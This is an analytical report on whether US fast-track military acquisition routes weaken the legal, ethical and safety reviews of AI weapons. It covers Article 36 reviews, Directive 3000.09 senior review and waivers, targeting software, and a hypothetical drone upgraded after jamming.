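# Do fast-track acquisition pathways erode ethical and safety review of military AI?

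## What does a fast-track route let a military skip?

Military procurement is how armed forces acquire weapons, vehicles, software and the services that keep them working. Most countries designed their process around large machines, and it is slow. The idea for the US Air Force's F-35 fighter dates from the mid-1990s, and the first deliveries came in 2011. Governments have since added fast-track pathways, which are procurement routes meant to field equipment sooner by dropping or shortening steps of the ordinary process. Armed forces increasingly buy artificial intelligence (AI) this way.

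Military AI is rarely a standalone product. It may be part of a drone that completes its attack after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link, an upgrade to sensors already in service, or headquarters software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets. Critics of fast-track routes fear that the skipped steps include reviews of whether such a system is lawful, safe, and consistent with the ethical principles the buying government has adopted. Assessing that concern requires knowing where those reviews normally occur in the acquisition process.

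### The ordinary cycle and its checks

Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide a typical procurement into six phases. Countries differ in the details, but each phase offers a place for a legal, ethical or safety check:

1. **Need.** The military works out what it lacks. Officials can ask here whether the job calls for AI at all, and whether forces could realistically use the system within the law.
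2. **Specification.** Engineers turn the need into technical requirements. A principle such as "reliability" has to become an error rate that a tester can measure.
3. **Tender.** Officials survey the market and invite offers, and suppliers learn what evidence they will have to produce.
4. **Selection.** The buyer evaluates offers, negotiates and chooses, ideally after testing the suppliers' claims independently. The contract then settles what the supplier must prove and who answers for failures.
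5. **Delivery.** The supplier hands over the system and the military tests whether to accept it.
6. **Review.** The military looks at how the system performs in service. For AI this includes what happens when the software changes.

That list mixes current practice with aspiration. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states apply their AI commitments in procurement, and they argue in much of their report that states should write those commitments into phases two and four.

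The legal weapons review, which determines whether forces can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare, comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it covers nearly the whole acquisition cycle. The United States never ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews as a matter of its own policy. The US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) also requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, under its Directive 3000.09. Operational testing, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions, is meant to come late in the cycle. "Responsible AI", the department's name for putting its 2020 AI ethical principles into practice,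 is supposed to apply throughout a system's life.

The ordinary process moves through phases in sequence, and each phase tends to end at a decision point where an official wants to see documents, such as a test report or a lawyer's opinion. Goussac and Boulanin describe these decision points as "important oversight and accountability mechanisms", though they also count the years they take. If a government removes a decision point, the duty to get the lawyer's opinion remains, but the process no longer includes the occasion on which somebody would have asked for it.

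### The four fast routes

An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a US government agreement, outside the standard procurement regulations, whose terms the two sides negotiate case by case. Congress first gave NASA the power to make these agreements in 1958, and the Defense Department now uses them most, mainly for prototypes. According to the National Law Review's *Other Transactions*, a 2025 guide for contractors, a prototype agreement must meet one of four conditions: a nonprofit research institution or a firm from outside the usual defence contractors takes a significant part; all the significant participants are small businesses or such firms; non-federal parties pay at least a third of the cost; or exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement. If the buyer held a competition for the prototype and announced at the start that production might follow, a successful prototype can go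 into production without a second competition.

Forces in or near combat can declare an urgent operational requirement, which permits purchase under shortened rules. The US calls this an "urgent operational need". The governing US instruction, which the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints with the service's own additions, covers equipment that a programme can field in under two years. It caps the estimated cost at $525 million for research, development and testing, or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. The procedures are "highly-tailored versions" of the normal ones. Officials run steps in parallel, may delegate approval to whatever level speeds up the process, and may authorise production after limited development. They must also make sure that auditors, contract managers, general counsel and, under the Air Force's additions, military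 lawyers know how urgent the need is, so that they act quickly.

A rapid capabilities office is a small military office that develops and fields selected systems quickly, with few layers of approval between the engineers and the final decision-maker. Such offices can be influential. In December 2025, the director of the Air Force's Rapid Capabilities Office approved the service's current rules on urgent buying while serving as its acting head of acquisition.

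An innovation marketplace is a catalogue of pre-assessed products that military units or offices can buy without a new competition. On Ukraine's Brave1 Market, which opened in April 2025, combat units choose from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and AI surveillance systems. Goussac and Boulanin cite a report that products must first pass a legal and ethical review, though there is little public information about how this review is done. The US Defense Department has a similar catalogue, the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace. Products in such catalogues are assessed before there is a specific buyer with a specific use in mind.

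| Route | Legal basis | Who approves | Time limit | What falls away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement | 10 U.S.C. § 4022 for prototypes, § 4021 for research | The contracting office, with senior sign-off on the largest agreements | None fixed | Most contracting law; a second competition before production |
| Urgent operational requirement (US) | Defense Department Instruction 5000.81 | The Joint Staff validates joint needs; each service validates its own | Under two years to fielding | Much documentation and many decision reviews; particular laws or policies, if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary agrees |
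| Rapid capabilities office | Usually the office's own charter | A senior official or small board | Varies | Intermediate layers of staff approval |
| Innovation marketplace | National rules | The unit or office that buys | Varies | A new competition for each purchase |

The rows are not exclusive. A rapid capabilities office can answer an urgent need by signing an OTA.

### Exempt from what?

The laws an OTA is exempt from are contracting laws. The National Law Review lists the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rulebook for US government contracts, along with the Competition in Contracting Act, the Cost Accounting Standards and the Contract Disputes Act. These govern how firms compete, how they account for costs and where the parties take disputes. None of them addresses whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Many other laws still apply to an OTA, including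 the statutes against false claims and kickbacks.

A military program exempt from contracting rules must still follow the law of war and weapons policy. Directive 3000.09 applies because of what a weapon can do, regardless of the kind of agreement that paid for it. If a review should have happened on a fast route and didn't, there are four possible reasons: someone with authority waived it, the system didn't meet the description that triggers it, the responsible office lacked the staff, or the rule applied and staff were available but neglected it.

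Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a weapon skipped review because it received a waiver or because the rules never required a review. After the Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, the trade publication Breaking Defense reported on a department statement about how often the directive had required a senior review. The reporter inferred that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The directive lets the Deputy Secretary waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". It can also be unclear when Article 36 requires a review, because the treaty defines neither "new" nor "weapons, means and methods of warfare". Software that ranks targets for a human to approve might fall outside the article, and nobody has settled when a retrained model counts as new.

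Lack of staff is also a real problem. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, lists workforce problems among the difficulties of the office that oversees Responsible AI. Neglect is the hardest of the four to document, because a review that nobody thought of leaves no records.

The parties to an other transaction agreement (OTA) negotiate its terms from scratch, so rights to data and audit exist only if someone bargains for them, and a reviewer may later need those rights. The urgent route, "rapid acquisition authority", reaches beyond contracting rules. It lets the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary, within limits, waive "a law, policy, directive, or regulation" where that would greatly accelerate delivery. A domestic waiver cannot release a government from its international obligations, including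 the law of war, but it could plausibly remove a step at which officials check compliance.

### A test for "keeping pace"

A review keeps pace with acquisition if the reviewers finish before forces field the system, examine the version that forces actually field, and have the power to stop or change it; otherwise, the review has lapsed.

In a hypothetical case, an army signs an OTA for a drone whose software recognises armoured vehicles. In March, a military lawyer who has the test results and the authority to hold up the purchase reviews version 1 and clears it. In May, the supplier retrains the software on new footage so that it also recognises trucks, and in June a brigade takes version 2 to the front. The lawyer never reviewed version 2, even though civilians also drive trucks. The review has lapsed without anyone waiving anything or breaking a contracting rule, and quite possibly everyone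 in the brigade believes that the drone has legal clearance.

Of the four ways a review can lapse, this looks like a missed trigger, because there was no rule that retraining counted as a new weapon. The OTA may not be to blame, since an army that bought the same drone under the FAR and accepted the same update in May would have fielded the same unreviewed software. The test can establish that a review lapsed, but showing that the fast route caused the lapse requires a comparison with what would have happened under the slow one.

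### Why militaries want speed

The first reason is the pace of software development. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. Both companies profit from faster buying, so their evidence deserves some discount, but the mismatch between software development and traditional acquisition is real and predates them. The traditional process assumes that requirements stay fixed and that a finished product will eventually be ready for testing. The software engineer Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" alternative in the 1980s because those assumptions had already failed for complex software. Machine learning widens the mismatch because developers keep retraining models on new data.

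The same property also makes AI harder to check. An aircraft part responds the same way to the same inputs, and engineers have had decades to refine their tests of it. The reliability of machine-learning systems is difficult to prove formally, so testers depend on simulations and trials, which show only some of the ways a system might fail. AI therefore increases both the pressure to shorten testing and the amount of testing a careful buyer would want.

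The second reason comes from the war in Ukraine. Russian jamming cuts the links that remotely piloted drones depend on, so Ukraine has introduced drones that can complete part of an attack on their own. Such an advantage can disappear within months as the other side adapts. For a country under invasion, slow procurement also leads to deaths, and any fair assessment of review has to count them. It is less clear how far this applies to a military at peace. Goussac and Boulanin caution that the lack of precise information makes it difficult to evaluate what AI has contributed in recent wars.

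Another source of pressure is competition with China, which declared in 2017 that it would speed up the "intelligentisation" of its forces. US officials had already framed AI as a competitive necessity in 2015. Britain, under less direct pressure, adopted a procurement model in 2024 that limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the command's stated purpose was to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology.

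### The two orders behind the American drive

By then, Hegseth had issued two orders that did much to set the current pace. The earlier, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), is a one-page memorandum dated 6 March. It made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all software development in business and weapon systems. It also made OTAs and commercial solutions openings the default instruments for programmes on that pathway that meet the statutory conditions. In a commercial solutions opening, the department publishes a problem and companies propose products to solve it.

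All of these mechanisms already existed. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the pathway's governing instruction under October 2020. The presumption changed, so that a programme office that once had to justify an OTA would now have to explain why it wanted an ordinary contract.

Hegseth also prohibited the services and agencies from adding restrictive guidance "on this point" beyond what statute requires. The ban concerns only the choice of contracting instrument, and the memorandum does not mention testing, weapons law or AI ethics. Still, a service that wanted to make its OTAs conditional on, for example, access to the supplier's test data might have to cite a statute requiring that condition. A wider overhaul followed in November 2025. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* presented its memoranda on the acquisition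 system, the requirements process and arms transfers together.

The second order is broader and blunter. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a six-page AI strategy that tells the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" lead the way. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to three million civilian and military staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy is dense with deadlines:

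- Officials who refuse a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) have seven days to justify the refusal.
- Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the leading seven.
- The CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models.
- The acquisition under secretary had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.
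- The seven projects had six months to give their first demonstrations.

The document also sets a standing target: suppliers' newest models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and the ability to do this becomes a "primary procurement criterion". This is probably the document's most demanding provision for reviewers trying to keep pace. A reviewer who starts on release day and needs six weeks would finish about twelve days after the model was due to reach users.

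Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and judged moving too slowly to be a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The metrics he ordered cover deployment speed, cycle time, usage, mission impact and objectivity, but not safety or legal compliance.

The strategy lists test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to eliminate. The under secretary for research and engineering is to run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by Congress. The board cannot waive operational testing of the largest programmes, because Congress has written that testing into law. Directive 3000.09, the AI ethical principles and the American requirement for legal weapons reviews are all department policy, and the strategy neither names them as barriers nor exempts them. It does not explain how the board's power fits with Directive 3000.09, under which waivers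 are reserved to the Deputy Secretary, and it does not require the board's waivers to be published. The CDAO, which oversees Responsible AI, has reported to the same under secretary since August 2025.

The strategy covers Responsible AI in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The section neither repeals nor mentions the 2020 principles, which call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It rules out models with ideological "tuning" and says that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The CDAO must then bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The principles still stand on paper, and GAO's auditors, writing nine months later, define Responsible AI as the approach that implements them and treat the strategy as a clarification of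 that approach.

The direction on suppliers affects the limits set by AI companies, whose usage policies can forbid things that the law allows. Some military buyers had been working within such limits. Once contracts permit any lawful use, the supplier's policy no longer restrains the buyer, and more depends on the government's own judgement of what is lawful. For weapons, the government makes that judgement in the legal review.

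President Trump has since reopened the weapons policy itself. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), an order dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and 120 days to revise its procurement processes so that new models arrive faster. It also requires "rigorous oversight" and calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would mitigate them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026.

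## Which reviews must a military AI system pass, and what triggers them?

An American weapon that uses AI can face a legal review, a review by senior Pentagon officials, testing, and a check against the Defense Department's AI ethical principles. Each has its own trigger, so a drone may need one but not another. Countries that belong to the treaty Additional Protocol I must conduct a legal review, but they decide for themselves what else to require.

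### The legal weapons review

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other rule of international law that binds that state. It contains no exception for urgency. As Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the words "some or all" let the reviewer do more than approve or reject a weapon. A state may not use a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances, but it can go ahead, with conditions, with one that would be unlawful only in some. For an AI system, these conditions might confine it to defence, limit it to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control whenever forces deploy it.

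The article does not name a reviewer. Some states have standing committees, while in others a single defence official may do the job. Buchan thinks a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could do it too, but doubts they would know enough about a complicated AI system or be able to reach the engineers who do. Reviewers work from technical specifications, test results and computer models, and for AI they must also understand how the developer trained the system. A system may separate combatants from civilians very well in trials, but if nobody can explain why, Buchan writes, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". That seems a little harsh, since a long test record is evidence even without an explanation, though mainly about places that resemble the test range.

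More than 170 states are party to the protocol. The United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to carry out legal reviews. The American government has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", which can bind states that never signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a duty. Buchan argues that both countries have a duty to conduct them. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war, and in his view a state cannot do that without reviewing a weapon before fielding it. This duty would be narrower than Article 36, because it would not apply during study and development and would cover only the law of war. If he is right, fielding an unreviewed American weapon through a fast route would breach international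 law as well as department policy.

Compliance is poor even where the duty is undisputed. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The figure is old, and states usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number could be higher. But the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan also accepts that fewer than half of NATO's members conduct formal Article 36 reviews, in a 2025 Lieber Institute article on lethal autonomous weapon systems, *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS*. Many countries may therefore have no legal review for a fast-track route to weaken.

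The American requirement comes from two department directives, 5000.01 on acquisition and 2311.01 on the law of war, and the department's Law of War Manual sets it out too. Khachatryan dates the practice to 1974. He describes military lawyers going through design notes, modelling data and the plan for using the weapon with three questions in mind:

- Does any treaty or customary rule ban the weapon?
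- Could forces use it in a way that breaks the rules on distinguishing civilians, on proportionality or on unnecessary suffering?
- Do its safeguards and human controls keep foreseeable use within the law?

A review can approve a system with conditions. One concept for a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, reportedly passed only for use on open battlefields until its sensors could better distinguish lawful targets from civilians and medical staff.

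Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats the duty for weapons with autonomous functions. It requires the services to ensure legal reviews of any "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of such weapons, so a purchase triggers a review and a later modification triggers another.

An ally that imports an American drone must conduct its own review rather than rely on the American one alone, because the weapon is new to that ally and must comply with its treaties. Khachatryan warns that the ally may struggle to get the evidence it needs. Anduril, for instance, treats its trained models as trade secrets, and under US export rules, critical software is locked inside encrypted modules.

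### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

No revised directive is public yet, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that Hegseth's January AI strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. That looks mistaken, because the strategy exempts nothing from the directive, and President Trump would have had little reason to order an update to the directive in June if it were no longer in force. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) still quoted the requirement as current policy in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence act. They also note that the department must brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the defence committees could learn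 of a revision before the public does.

The directive's central term is "autonomous weapon system", meaning a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that will attack unless somebody stops it counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a drone that an operator sends to hit any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon.

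Autonomous weapons need senior review by default. Four kinds of weapon do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets, not people
- human-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

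Weapons on this list must still meet the rest of the directive, including its testing rules. The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon system. When the current version came out, Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said cyber systems were excluded because other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add another requirement (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

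A weapon that needs senior review must get approval from three officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The officials mostly examine designs and plans in the first review and want results in the second.

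| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that interfaces, doctrine and training allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and monitoring can detect changes in surroundings, data inputs and use |
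| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Ethical principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency with them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The requirement for approval before development is hard to apply to fast purchases. Outside the largest programmes, "formal development" begins after a preliminary design review at the end of a risk-reduction phase. Those steps belong to the ordinary acquisition cycle, and a firm that designs a drone with its own money may be well past that stage before the department hears of the product. The directive requires both approvals when the department develops a weapon and then fields it, which suggests that a finished commercial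 product needs only the approval before fielding, when a unit may already be waiting for delivery.

"Fielding" is defined much more broadly, as making a weapon available for operational use "regardless of the acquisition approach". This includes prototypes but not tests, exercises or experiments. Buying through an OTA therefore cannot exempt a weapon from senior review, but it may well delay the point at which review is first required.

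The process also depends on someone recognising that a weapon needs review. The services submit their own weapons, and they can ask a working group of policy, legal, testing and AI staff for advice on whether a particular weapon qualifies. Department guidance is supposed to make programmes on every acquisition route record why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run operations, must make sure that units do not use or modify an exempt weapon in ways its exemption does not cover. The experts Breaking Defense interviewed in 2023 thought the working group and a new flowchart had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons.

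### What the urgent-need waiver removes

In cases of urgent military need, any official who conducts senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. The waiver can cover paragraph 1.2.c of the directive, which requires the approvals, and section 4, which lists what the officials must verify. Together they make up the whole senior review. The rest of the directive stays in force, including the requirement to design for human judgement, the testing rules, the ethical principles and the services' duty to ensure a legal review.

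The waiver therefore leaves the legal review in place, but three senior officials no longer have to verify that lawyers have completed it. The waiver also removes the directive's requirement to coordinate the review with the department's general counsel, so a service could review its own weapon without any outside lawyer checking the result.

Congress has responded by requiring the department to report annually through 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the department must also notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act does not require an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. The public learns even less than Congress, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker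 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

A Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and create a central repository for failures and near misses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it does not directly address the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review, so it is unclear whether that power would remain.

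### Ethical principles in the United States and Britain

The Defense Department's 2020 principles have no approval stage of their own. Directive 3000.09 makes them binding for weapons by requiring that the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with them. How much that demands depends on the principle:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
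- **Equitable:** the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods and data sources are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing within those uses continues across its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

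It is much harder to judge whether steps against bias have been deliberate enough than to test whether an off switch works. The directive requires two offices to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. When a weapon goes to senior review, the three officials must verify that it is consistent with the principles. A semi-autonomous drone does not go through that review, so its service has to judge compliance largely for itself. The CDAO monitors and advises but has no veto under the directive.

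Congress set firmer requirements in the 2026 defence act. The act requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. It also requires assessments of the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year within the department. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a small number of users. A targeting tool built for one headquarters, for example, could easily fall below the threshold.

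Britain's counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A joint service publication (JSP) normally has a first part that defence staff must follow and a second part that advises them how to comply. The 2024 document is a first part, so it is binding. It covers AI across defence, including in weapons, and builds on five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Senior officers in the main defence organisations are responsible for ensuring that their staff apply these principles. The ministry can change this policy but not Britain's duty to conduct legal reviews, which comes from Article 36.

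### Software that proposes targets

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and Article 36 only to weapons, means and methods of warfare. Headquarters software that proposes targets is a borderline case under both. Lawyers often argue about two such systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas. Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, and Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the output, and more senior intelligence officers make the final decision.

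Buchan thinks both systems need legal review. He adopts a definition of "means of warfare" that includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Software that finds people and buildings to attack fits this definition even though humans make the final decision, while software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. Klaudia Klonowska, another lawyer whose work he discusses, thinks such systems amount to methods of warfare, which is enough to require review.

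The answer is different in the United States, which, Buchan notes, reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 Army regulation limits a system's components to those with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", and Lavender injures nobody directly. The Netherlands and Switzerland define a system more broadly and would include a targeting sensor that is a critical part of a missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon because it runs without interruption from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. With Lavender, analysts interrupt the process. Under the American rules, similar software could well avoid both the legal review and Directive 3000.09.

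Netta Goussac, who co-wrote the report on procurement phases, and the law professor Rain Liivoja consider this way of deciding too legalistic. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), they favour a functional approach, in which officials list what a system does, ask whether international law regulates any of it, and review the system if so. Under this approach, Lavender would be reviewed without any argument over definitions. But the approach is only advice on good practice, so an office in a hurry can decline to follow it.

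Some American analysts want the directive to cover more software. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande note that the directive already defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, although people still picture a drone or a munition. They would extend the term to software that commands such weapons and can select and engage targets without a human. They also want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so they are unlikely to be proposing this to slow adoption. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update.

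Even the wider definition would exclude software if a human approves each of its suggestions, however quickly. Gallego raised this gap in his June letter when he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. The current text addresses that risk only if the software is part of a weapon system.

### Software that changes after its review

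Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and lawyers disagree about when a software change makes an old weapon new. Buchan would require another review after a "material change", such as modifying software that defends a military's own network so that it pursues attackers into their networks. He would not require one after a drone was made smaller and lighter to save fuel, and he rejects the view that AI needs continuous review throughout its life. Australia's official guide, however, extends legal review of autonomous weapons from inception through in-service use. Britain said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review.

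Under all of these approaches, a drone that gained the ability to attack by itself would need another legal review. They differ over retraining that changes the drone's mistakes but not its job. A new version might recognise tanks better in snow but mistake tractors for tanks more often in summer. Because the drone's purpose has not changed, a busy office could call the update immaterial, and only testing would show otherwise. Buchan's test is sensible as law, but it depends on somebody measuring the change before deciding whether it needs a review.

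Systems that keep learning in the field are harder still, because they have no release date on which to ask the question. Buchan acknowledges that such systems may develop behaviour that nobody saw in training, including breaches of international law. Directive 3000.09 addresses this mainly through testing. The services must watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order tests of later changes. The directive does not require the results to go to the lawyer who cleared the original version.

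The directive requires a new review of an autonomous weapon that has already passed senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Semi-autonomous weapons have no such approval to compare changes against.

Goussac and Liivoja observe in their Lieber Institute article that buying some military AI is more like buying a service than buying goods, and that a linear review process fits it poorly. A lawyer who had to review a new version in full every week would probably either delay the updates or stop checking them closely. Several proposals for repeated legal review therefore try to make each round lighter.

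### One drone, from prototype to independent attack

Suppose the US Army signs an OTA for 200 prototype attack drones. The software marks armoured vehicles on the operator's screen, the operator picks one, and the drone homes in on it. The Army must arrange a legal review because it intends to acquire a weapon with semi-autonomous functions. The drone does not need senior review because a human selects each target, though the programme should record that reasoning. The testing rules and the ethical principles also apply.

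If the Army had bought the same software for an unarmed surveillance drone, Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons would not have applied. The American legal review probably would not have happened until someone connected the software to a munition.

Soldiers first try the drones on a training range. The drones count as fielded only when a brigade takes 50 of them on a combat deployment a few months later. By then, lawyers should have finished their review and testers their operational tests, and the Army must certify that it has trained the operators. But the change to fielding would be easy to miss, because the brigade has the same drones under the same agreement as before, and no delivery or signature marks it.

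Then enemy jamming starts to cut the radio link, and the supplier offers an update. In one version, a drone that loses contact keeps flying towards the vehicle its operator has already picked. Under the directive, this counts as terminal guidance, so the drone remains semi-autonomous. The update is still a modification, so the Army has to arrange a legal review, and testers should check that the drone does not start following something else.

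In another version, which might look almost identical to the brigade, the drone may choose a different vehicle of the same type if the original has gone. The operator has then approved a type of target and the software picks the individual vehicle, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The directive expressly covers modifications of non-autonomous weapons, so three senior officials must approve the drone before the brigade uses the update. They may also have to approve it before development if the Army pays for enough engineering work to count as formal development. Lawyers must review it again under the American rules, and a treaty party would have to conduct a new Article 36 review under Buchan's test.

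The brigade's commander may feel unable to wait for those signatures. The Deputy Secretary could waive them, but the Army would still have to complete the legal review and the testing, and the department would have to notify Congress within 30 days.

Fury, an autonomous jet that Anduril is developing to fly alongside crewed US fighters, shows how easily people can misplace the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Khachatryan warns in his Lieber Institute article that a single software update could let it engage targets with minimal human input. He expects it to operate as a semi-autonomous system in which a human authorises each attack. But elsewhere in the article, he describes controls under which the aircraft proceeds unless a supervising pilot vetoes the attack within a set time. Under the directive's definition, an aircraft with those controls is autonomous and needs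 senior review even without the update.

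## What happens to safeguards in an other transaction agreement?

In the drone example, the Army had to arrange a legal review however it bought the drones. Its lawyers and testers would still have needed information that only the supplier had, such as test results, a description of the training data and notice of each new version. Under an OTA, the supplier generally has to provide this information only if the agreement requires it. An agreements officer, a government official with authority to sign OTAs, settles those terms.

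### From problem statement to production

An OTA for new technology often starts with a problem rather than a detailed specification. For the drones, the problem might be how to destroy armoured vehicles when jamming cuts the radio link. Starting with a problem suits a buyer who does not know what companies can offer, but somebody still has to decide how often the software may mistake a tractor for a tank.

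The Army then invites proposals. The FAR restricts what officials may discuss with bidders during a competition, but under an OTA they can share draft terms with a company and revise them together. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) cites one official who said proposals arrive one to two months after an OTA solicitation, compared with three to six months under the FAR. A lawyer or tester who joined these talks could ask for data while the company still wanted to win the work, but the OTA statute does not require the buyer to invite one.

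Selection can also be quick. The Space Force used oral presentations to choose suppliers for a satellite command system, which cut two to three months from an expected five-month process. Losing bidders have fewer ways to object than under the FAR, though the National Law Review guide notes that the Court of Federal Claims has begun to interpret its power to hear OTA disputes more broadly. Having fewer ways to protest is probably only a small loss for safety, since rivals usually protest about unfair competition.

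The two sides then negotiate terms from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". The usual starting points differ:

| Safeguard | FAR contract | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Standard clauses let the government inspect and test goods before accepting them; tests of a model's accuracy, or of later versions, need extra wording | Whatever the parties agree |
| Data and intellectual property | Regulations set baseline rights, which depend partly on who paid for development | Whatever the parties agree |
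| Audit and cost records | Many non-commercial contracts must follow federal cost accounting standards, and officials find it easier to involve the department's auditors | Mostly negotiated, though the law gives GAO access to records under many larger prototype agreements |
| Termination | The government can end the contract on its own; the contractor generally cannot | Some agreements let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent |
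| AI ethical principles | No standard clause appears to apply them | Whatever the parties agree |

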